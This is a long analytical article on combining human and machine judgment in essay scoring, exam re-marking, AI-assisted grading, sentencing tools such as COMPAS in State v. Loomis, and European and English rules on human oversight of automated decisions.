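The human and machine scores never differ by more than a point, and their weighted kappa is 0.86, which meets the Texas requirement for essays. But the machine does not evaluate arguments, and both scorers give higher scores to a long, weak essay than to a short, strong one.

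The human rater and the machine would also agree if the rater ignored length but better writers tended to write more. Length can therefore be useful evidence of quality. The TOEFL engine uses the number of sentences as one sign of how fully a writer has developed an idea, alongside measures of coherence and relevance to the question. But length can stop indicating quality once students learn that longer essays score higher.

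In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), models including GPT-4 and Gemini answered GRE questions, and human raters and e-rater scored the essays. ETS reports that e-rater gave them higher scores than the human raters did. Language models write fluent sentences with few errors, which e-rater's features reward even if the reasoning is thin. Close agreement between e-rater and human raters on students' essays did not reveal this weakness, because fluency and reasoning usually go together in students' writing.

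Researchers therefore need evidence of validity other than agreement between human and machine scores. They can change an essay's length without changing its argument, compare its score with the student's other writing, or submit essays designed to get undeserved scores.

### Essays written to fool the machine

For a study published in 2001 as *Stumping e-rater*, Powers and colleagues at ETS invited writing experts to trick e-rater. The experts were better at getting scores that were too high than too low. One repeated the same paragraphs many times. Les Perelman, a former writing director at MIT, later worked with students to build the BABEL generator, which turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Several engines gave its essays high scores.

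One reply is that designers can detect such tricks. ETS researchers built a filter to detect BABEL essays. The Texas engine gives zero to essays made up mostly of repeated or copied text, and sends essays with unfamiliar vocabulary to people. It also sends an essay to an expert if its two models' scores differ by more than a point.

Filters work best against tricks that designers already know about, so a human reader is stronger protection. If a person gives a nonsense essay a 1 and the machine gives it a 6, both the averaging and the check designs bring in a second person and discard the machine's score. If the machine scores alone and no filter catches the essay, a 10% random sample would miss it nine times out of ten.

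Defenders of the scoring engines also point out that a student can't run a nonsense generator in a supervised exam. But students can still memorise impressive passages and adapt them to the question. ETS analysts use software to check all GRE essays for text shared with other sources, but a student who has memorised original passages would be harder to catch.

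## What happens when a grader sees the machine's mark first?

A grader who sees a mark before giving their own usually ends up close to it, whether or not it is right. Most of the evidence comes from examiners who could see a colleague's mark. Experiments with AI marks are recent, and most don't test whether it matters who marks first, so it is still uncertain how much graders would benefit from marking before they see the AI's mark.

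### When examiners can see a colleague's mark

British exam boards often have senior examiners re-mark some of the students' answer papers that their colleagues have marked. In blind re-marking, the second examiner gets a clean copy. In sighted re-marking, they can see the first examiner's mark and usually the comments too.

In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts, half of them clean and half with the original marks and comments. The new marks differed from the originals by an average of 5.51 when the examiners worked blind and 2.74 when they could see the originals, according to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), a report by Ofqual, England's exams regulator.

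Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, found a larger effect with 200 English scripts from the GCSE, an exam that pupils take at about 16. Two experienced examiners each re-marked half of the scripts blind and the other half with the original mark visible, on a scale from 0 to 40. They gave exactly the original mark to 3% of the scripts when working blind and 36% when it was visible.

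The original marks averaged 22.1. The two examiners averaged 25.3 when they marked blind and 22.7 when they could see the original marks, so seeing those marks moved them about 80% of the way from their own standard to the original one. In advice experiments, people who have already answered typically move about a third of the way toward the advice.

The mark itself may matter more than the comments. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes a study by Newton (1996) of mathematics scripts that kept their comments, ticks and crosses but had their marks removed. These annotations did not significantly increase agreement. But such an effect is unlikely to show up in mathematics. *Examiners' annotations* cites Laming's suggestion that other people's notes sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain, which probably happens more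 often with essays.

The effect of seeing an earlier mark doesn't appear in every study. Wilmut (1984) compared clean scripts, scripts with only the marks removed and scripts with everything visible, and found no difference in examiners' decisions.

### Why agreement doesn't show that the marks are right

Suppose one examiner gives an essay 15 and a second would give it 12 unaided. If the second examiner sees the 15 and moves halfway, they give 13.5, and the gap between the two marks shrinks from 3 to 1.5. In general,

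gap after seeing the mark = gap without seeing it × (1 − share of the way moved)

The formula doesn't include the essay's true mark, so the gap shrinks by the same amount whether the first examiner was right or wrong. Murphy's examiners halved the gap, but we can't tell from that alone whether their marks became more accurate.

An exam board may overestimate its examiners' accuracy if it checks them by sighted re-marking, in which the second examiner can see the first one's mark. Ofqual cites a 2012 study by Billington that found this. Platforms have the same problem when their auditors can see an AI's labels.

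A second examiner who sees the first examiner's mark may have good reason to agree with it. Massey and Foulkes (1994), quoted by Meadows and Billington, argue that "independence between assessment judgements is not itself virtuous". The aim is a fair mark, and the first examiner may have noticed something in the essay that the second would have missed.

A better test is whether sighted marks also agree more closely with other examiners' blind marks. The table shows the correlations for Vidal Rodeiro's English scripts.

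| | Original mark | Blind re-mark by assistant examiners | Blind re-mark by experienced examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mark | 1 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sighted re-mark | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Re-marks made with the original marks visible agreed slightly better with the blind re-marks than the original marks did, so the second examiners probably improved on the original marks. But the improvement was far smaller than the correlation of 0.93 might suggest.

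Averaging the original mark with the experienced examiners' blind mark would have done about as well as sighted re-marking. Calculated from these figures, the average's correlation with the assistants' marks would be about 0.75, compared with 0.74 for the sighted re-marks. This method requires the same amount of re-marking and would also give the exam board a record of two independent opinions.

Ofqual compared sighted and blind re-marking using 32 examiners and 280 scripts that had already been reviewed. It estimated each script's true mark by averaging all its blind re-marks. A sighted review came slightly closer to this estimate than a single blind re-mark did, even though the average included that re-mark. A likely reason is that a sighted review draws on two people's judgments, whereas a blind re-mark uses only one. The study didn't test averaging the original mark with a blind one.

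The most accurate method was to have two examiners mark blind, then compare their marks and agree on a final one. This put 86% of final marks within two marks of the estimate, compared with 74% of the original marks. It is also the closest of these methods to a human-first sequence, because each examiner recorded a mark before seeing the other's. But it beat the sighted review by only 5 or 6 percentage points, and it required a second new examiner and about six minutes of discussion per script. This extra work could explain the gain just as well as the order of marking does.

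An independent second mark also adds less when examiners already agree. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which the correlation between biology teachers' marks rose from 0.64 for individuals to 0.84 for averages of two. A recent study of more than 500,000 marks from real exams found only small improvements from a second mark, perhaps because modern exams leave less room for disagreement.

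### When two graders see the same wrong mark

Suppose an essay deserves 12 and an AI gives it 15. A grader who would have given it 12 sees the AI's mark and moves 40% of the way:

12 + 0.4 × (15 − 12) = 13.2

If a second grader sees the same AI mark and reacts in the same way, they also give 13.2, and so the average is 13.2. Real graders make mistakes of their own, but the result is similar. If one would have given 11 and the other 13, seeing the AI's mark moves them to 12.6 and 13.8, which again average 13.2. Averaging cancels out the graders' own errors but leaves the part they took from the AI:

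error left in the average = share of the way moved × the AI's error

Adding more graders doesn't reduce this error if they all see the same AI mark. The table compares four ways of marking the essay.

| Method | Final mark |
|---|---|
| Average of two graders who didn't see the AI's mark | 12 |
| Average of the same two graders and the AI | 13 |
| Average of two graders who saw the AI's mark | 13.2 |
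| Average of those two graders and the AI | 13.8 |

In the last row, the AI's mark has 60% of the weight, although it is only one of the three marks in the average.

Seeing the AI's mark first can also defeat a check meant to catch the AI's errors. Suppose a testing programme sends an essay to another reader whenever the grader and the AI differ by more than two marks. A grader who would have given 12 alone might give 13.2 after seeing the AI's 15, which cuts the difference from 3 marks to 1.8, so the essay never reaches another reader.

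Moving towards the AI's mark helps when the AI is right and the grader is wrong, but it can do the most harm when the AI makes the same mistake on every script. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI marks for essays averaged about 52 when the AI had no sample scripts, while human marks averaged 66. Giving the AI the mark scheme raised its average by only about one mark. If every grader moved 40% of the way to marks like these, the class average would fall by about 5.6 marks.

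Adding sample scripts raised the AI's average to 64. But the human markers agreed poorly with one another, so an AI could match their average without being able to tell a good essay from a bad one.

### Experiments with AI marks

The largest recent experiment tested whether it matters who teachers think gave a mark. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed student work with a deliberately wrong grade to more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They told some teachers that an AI had given the grade and others that another teacher had.

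The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the grade was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger with the AI label. This suggests that teachers corrected less of the unfairness when they thought a machine had set the grade. For example, if they left grades one mark too low on average when they thought a colleague had set them, they would leave grades 1.22 marks too low with the AI label. The percentage alone doesn't show how many wrong grades the teachers caught, but it implies that they left some of the unfairness uncorrected even when they thought another teacher was responsible.

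Both groups saw a wrong grade, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label. It can't show what the teachers would have done if they had graded the work first.

In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced English teachers marked 50 essays, then saw an AI's scores, confidence and explanations, and could revise their marks. No group saw the AI's scores first, so the study could not compare the two sequences.

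Another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, was designed to show teachers no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with reasons, with some of the AI's grades deliberately wrong. It could show how often teachers reject bad advice and whether reasons help, but not whether marking the work before seeing the AI's grade makes a difference.

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests withholding an AI's decision until the end to reduce automation bias and anchoring. This is a sensible precaution, because the studies of human examiners show that even trained professionals stay close to a mark they can see.

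Those studies are a weaker guide to how large the effect would be with AI. The examiners saw a trained colleague's marking, and teachers may treat a machine's mark differently, as the Greek experiment suggests. One AI may also repeat the same mistake across thousands of scripts, whereas mistakes vary from one colleague to another.

The studies of blind and sighted re-marking compare graders who see an earlier mark with graders who never see it. In a human-first sequence, graders see the machine's mark after recording their own, and they might then move as far towards it as if they had seen it first. A direct test would randomly assign scripts to graders who see the AI's mark at the start, after recording their own, or never. It would include some deliberately wrong AI marks and compare the final marks with those of a separate panel working blind.

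### Marks and written feedback

*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study with 19 school teachers. The teachers valued the AI's quick written feedback, which pointed out misconceptions and next steps, but they distrusted its scores and wanted people to oversee them. They also encountered comments that didn't match the grades.

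A teacher who changes only the AI's mark can easily create a mismatch between the mark and the comments. If an AI gives an essay 15 and writes comments to justify it, and the teacher lowers the mark to 12 but keeps the comments, they will be too favourable for the new mark. The student would still learn from the AI's mistaken view of the essay, even though the teacher chose the mark.

The AI's comments could also influence the mark, even when its number is hidden. Vidal Rodeiro points out that notes on a script may direct a second examiner's attention to what the first noticed and away from what the first missed. A teacher who wants an independent opinion would do better to decide on a mark before reading the AI's mark or comments.

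The pilot recorded what teachers thought of the AI's feedback. It didn't measure whether the feedback changed their marks or helped students learn.

### What the rules in England allow

In England, an AI can't be the only or main marker for a regulated qualification. Williamson (2026) explains in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that the regulator requires human judgment in marking decisions. Gateway Qualifications says in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that the rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

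This rule determines who must make the judgment, but not what that person may see beforehand. An examiner who saw an AI's mark and moved 80% of the way to it, as Vidal Rodeiro's examiners did with a colleague's marks, would formally be the marker but would contribute only a fifth of the result. According to Williamson, how much human involvement is enough is a key question that regulators still have to answer.

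Under the English rule, a person is involved in every mark. Texas lets a machine score most answers alone, but it hides the machine's score from the people who do grade so that they judge independently.

Ofqual supports research into using AI to check human marking, an arrangement in which an examiner can mark first without seeing the machine's output. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) compared human and AI marks on 70 handwritten exams and recommends a similar role for AI as a "second grader" that flags disagreements. Whoever resolves those disagreements would still need a clean copy to give an independent mark.

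The order also matters when students challenge a result. Exam boards in England review the original marking rather than re-mark the work, according to OCR (2016), one of the boards. In January 2026, Ofqual's head told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if an AI had been the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). If boards kept their present procedure, the human reviewer would see the AI's mark from the start.

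## Does judging first make the decider more accountable?

Judging first makes it easier for others to check how a person used a machine's output. There is little evidence that it makes people feel more responsible. It makes them answer for their decisions only if someone reads the record and can act on it. Experiments on accountability have mostly tested whether people behave differently when they expect to justify themselves, which is separate from whether they judge first.

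### Three meanings of accountability

In one sense, people are accountable if they have to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A judge answers to an appeal court in this way, and a moderator to a manager. In a second sense, people are accountable if they feel responsible. A moderator may regard a wrongly removed post as their own mistake even if nobody asks about it. In a third sense, a decision is accountable if someone else can later work out from records how it was made.

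A person can be accountable in one sense and not in the others. A judge may have to defend a sentence on appeal but leave no record of how much a risk score influenced it. A moderator may leave a complete log that nobody reads. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) divides responsibility further, into eight notions. Its survey about bail had separate questions on whether an adviser had caused a new offence, had the authority to prevent it and should justify its advice.

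Recording a first answer directly helps only with the third sense of accountability. The record could also help an appeal court or a manager ask better questions, if they can see it. It might make people feel more responsible, because someone who has written down an answer can't easily claim that the machine's answer was the only one available, but this is a guess.

### What a log of first answers reveals

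Suppose two judges each decide 100 cases, and each judge's final decision matches a tool's recommendation in 90 of them. Neither judge changes an initial decision that matches the recommendation.

| Cases out of 100 | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision matches the tool | 90 | 90 |
| First decision already matched | 88 | 60 |
| Switched to the tool's recommendation | 2 | 30 |
| Kept a different decision | 10 | 10 |

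The two records look the same unless they include the judges' first decisions, which show that Judge A switched to the tool's answer in 2 of 12 disagreements and Judge B in 30 of 40. This doesn't prove that Judge B did anything wrong, because the tool may have been right in most of those 30 cases, but an auditor would know which files to read. Judge A could also use the log to answer an accusation of rubber-stamping.

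*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a detailed log of this kind for accountants. The accountant first records an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level, while the software hides the language model's output. The software then shows the model's conclusion with links to its sources. The accountant rates how far they agree with it, notes any evidence that they or the model missed, explains where their reasoning differs from the model's and signs a final conclusion. A program rejects any record with these steps out of order.

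Huang and colleagues call it "an open behavioral question" whether the first estimate reduces harmful reliance or just ties the accountant to a wrong number. Their proposed experiment wouldn't answer it, because every participant would give a first estimate. Their design also requires a responsible person to sign the conclusion, but they don't treat the signature as evidence that the conclusion will be more accurate. Their program can confirm that an accountant filled in a field, but not that they thought about what they entered.

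### How people could defeat the log

Someone in a hurry can enter "release" or "50%" as a first answer in every case and then copy the algorithm's advice. This is fairly easy to spot, because the first answers take only a few seconds and have nothing to do with the files.

A defensive first answer is harder to spot, because a judge who knows how a tool adds up its points can work out the recommendation in advance and enter it as their own view. The log would then appear to show independent agreement in case after case, which protects the judge from blame better than having no log. A court could test for this by choosing some cases at random and telling the judge beforehand that the tool's recommendation will not be shown. If the judge's first decisions match the recommendation in 70% of those cases but 90% of the others, they are probably not independent when the judge expects to see a recommendation.

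A judge could also protect themselves by always recording the stricter option first. A judge who writes "detain" and then releases the defendant on the tool's recommendation can point to the first answer if the defendant commits a crime. The tool would seem responsible for releases the judge would have made anyway.

The temptation to use these tricks depends on how the log is used. If managers punish reviewers for abandoning a correct first answer, reviewers will learn not to change their minds, even when the advice is good. If only researchers see the log, with the names removed, reviewers have less reason to manipulate it, but nobody can use it to question a particular decision. An organisation may therefore have to choose between an accurate record and one it can use against individuals.

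### Does expecting to justify a decision reduce automation bias?

Much of the evidence comes from simulated flying. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students steered a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced when they needed to act. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges never were. Of six events that the aid failed to announce, students who had it missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 among students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it followed it about four times out of six. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right.

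In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces such mistakes. People who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Wilkins lists this study among those in which accountability improved performance, in a thesis on accountability in work with automation.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation did better than those who didn't. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also reports that students and pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

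Conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so these results don't show that feeling accountable causes people to check more. Students and pilots may have differed because pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter's instruction adds little. If that is right, telling judges or professional examiners that someone will review their work may not change much either.

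Expecting scrutiny could make people use good advice less. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla reason in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who are more accountable for a decision examine advice more critically, and so pay more attention to an algorithm's imperfect record. They designed an experiment to test whether this weakens the benefit of telling people that an algorithm is highly, but not perfectly, accurate.

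Someone who expects to defend a written first answer might study the case more carefully before writing it. They might also become more reluctant to abandon that answer, a risk Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The simulator experiments can't show which effect is stronger, because they tested accountability without asking for first answers.

### Whom do observers blame?

Kentucky's judges became more lenient when they began to receive lenient recommendations, and Albright suggested that the recommendations shielded them from blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* tested whether the public blames judges less when they follow an algorithm. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, and in others it had recommended prison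 and the judge had overruled it.

Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. In two samples totaling about 2,800 respondents, the judge received about 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale after following the algorithm than after deciding alone, and about 6 points more after overruling it. These differences were small and did not appear in a third sample. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but that did not reduce the blame they placed on the judge.

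This doesn't rule out Albright's explanation. Judges may care more about how colleagues, politicians or newspapers would react than about public reaction, and may believe a recommendation protects them even if it doesn't.

Respondents tended to blame the judge more if they thought the algorithm's judgment had replaced the judge's own. An answer recorded before the judge saw the algorithm's advice could show that the judge had formed a view independently. Such a record might reduce blame, but its effect is unknown because respondents never saw one.

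*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found that following advice does reduce punishment. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person. Another 633 people then learned what the advice was and what each person had chosen, and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point they spent took three from the person they punished.

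| What the person did before keeping all 100 points | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Received no advice | 5.41 |
| Followed an AI's advice to keep them | 4.33 |
| Followed a person's advice to keep them | 4.35 |
| Ignored an AI's advice to share | 6.03 |
| Ignored a person's advice to share | 6.21 |

People punished a selfish choice less if it followed advice and more if it went against advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no clear difference. They also punished generous choices slightly more if the person had gone against advice to be selfish. They considered selfish people who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a person's, but didn't punish them more.

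The two experiments may have had different results because one was about selfishness and the other about an honest mistake. Advice to be selfish makes a selfish choice look less deliberate, but advice does less to excuse a judge, whose job is to assess it. The results for defiance still matter wherever a log records the machine's recommendations, because anyone reading the log can see every override. People who fear punishment for defying advice then have another reason to follow it, whether or not they answered first.

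### When the person is in charge only on paper

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that a person with little control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the system and the organisation that built it. A moderator with ten seconds to approve each of an AI's decisions would be in the operator's position.

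Organisations can also shift blame onto the machine. *The Accountability Transfer Problem* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, describes a company that blamed its AI when patients sued over denials its own staff had approved. In both situations, the people who designed the process avoid responsibility.

Judging first answers part of Elish's objection, because the moderator has to form a view before seeing the AI's verdict and so has at least some influence on the result. But it doesn't give them more time, better information or the authority to overrule the AI. The log could also make them easier to blame, since it would show whether they gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one or kept a wrong judgment after seeing the AI's correct one.

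Logs from many moderators can shift blame from the individual to the tool or the working conditions. Suppose 50 moderators review similar posts, 40 are right at first, and 30 of those 40 switch after seeing the AI's wrong label. The label, the screen or the time limit would be a much more plausible cause than carelessness by 30 people. The logs protect moderators only if someone outside the company can see the combined results and the logs also record how long moderators had and what happened to those who disagreed with the AI.

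### *State v. Loomis* and its warnings

An American sentencing case shows what a court loses when a judge doesn't record a decision before seeing an algorithm's advice. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated him high risk on all three scales. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

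Loomis argued that the court's use of the scores had violated his right to due process. At a later hearing, the judge said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without them. That may be true, since the judge had given other reasons for it. But nobody could check, because the judge had not recorded a sentence before seeing the scores.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the judge's explanation and upheld the sentence. Under the ruling, judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. They must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

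The court also required written warnings with the scores. Judges must be told, for example, that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

The ruling does not require judges to choose a sentence before reading the score, so a judge can read the score first and then find independent reasons for a sentence that the score influenced. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. It is hard to tell from a final sentence which of these a judge did, and a record of the judge's answer before seeing the score would make it easier to check. Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could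 follow the instructions in practice. He expected a high score to make a lenient sentence much less likely, even with the warnings.

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans who had served on juries. Participants judged 50 real cases with known outcomes. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed how likely participants thought a new crime was and how confident they felt, but not whether they granted bail. Simpler wording made no difference, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the machine's predictions were.

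The warnings also had no effect on bail decisions when participants saw the prediction without deciding first, so prior commitment to an answer can't explain why the warnings failed. Participants followed the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for accuracy. But they mainly rejected the advice that was closer to the truth, so the warnings made them more suspicious without making them better at spotting mistakes.

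These participants were not judges, and a judge who has to write reasons for a sentence may take a warning more seriously. The result still gives reason to doubt that a list of cautions can replace a recorded first answer.

### Do European rules require people to judge first?

The main European rules require human involvement but don't specify whether the person must judge before or after seeing the algorithm's advice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include cases where the person has given explicit consent.

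In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on it when making the final choice about a loan. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on a machine's recommendation.

The ruling makes the employee's actual influence important, and the answers employees give before seeing the score would be useful evidence of it. If loan officers abandon their first answer whenever it differs from the score, the bank is drawing strongly on the score. If their first answers often match the score anyway, a high rate of agreement is less suspicious. The GDPR doesn't require a bank to collect this evidence. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes Ruschemeier and Hondrich's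 argument that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort decisions that people supposedly control.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with automation bias directly, but it also doesn't say whether people should judge before or after seeing the system's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both may still know what the system found. The Act won't be fully in force until 2028, so nobody can yet tell how well these requirements work.

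Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on users' complaints about moderation, and bars the platform from making those decisions solely by automated means. Like England's rule on exam marking, it requires a person to take part. But the platform decides what that person sees first, so the reviewer may see the AI's reasons for the original verdict before looking at the post.

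Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in 2025, makes them personally responsible for anything produced in their name, including with the help of AI. A judge is equally responsible whether they read an AI's summary before or after the evidence.
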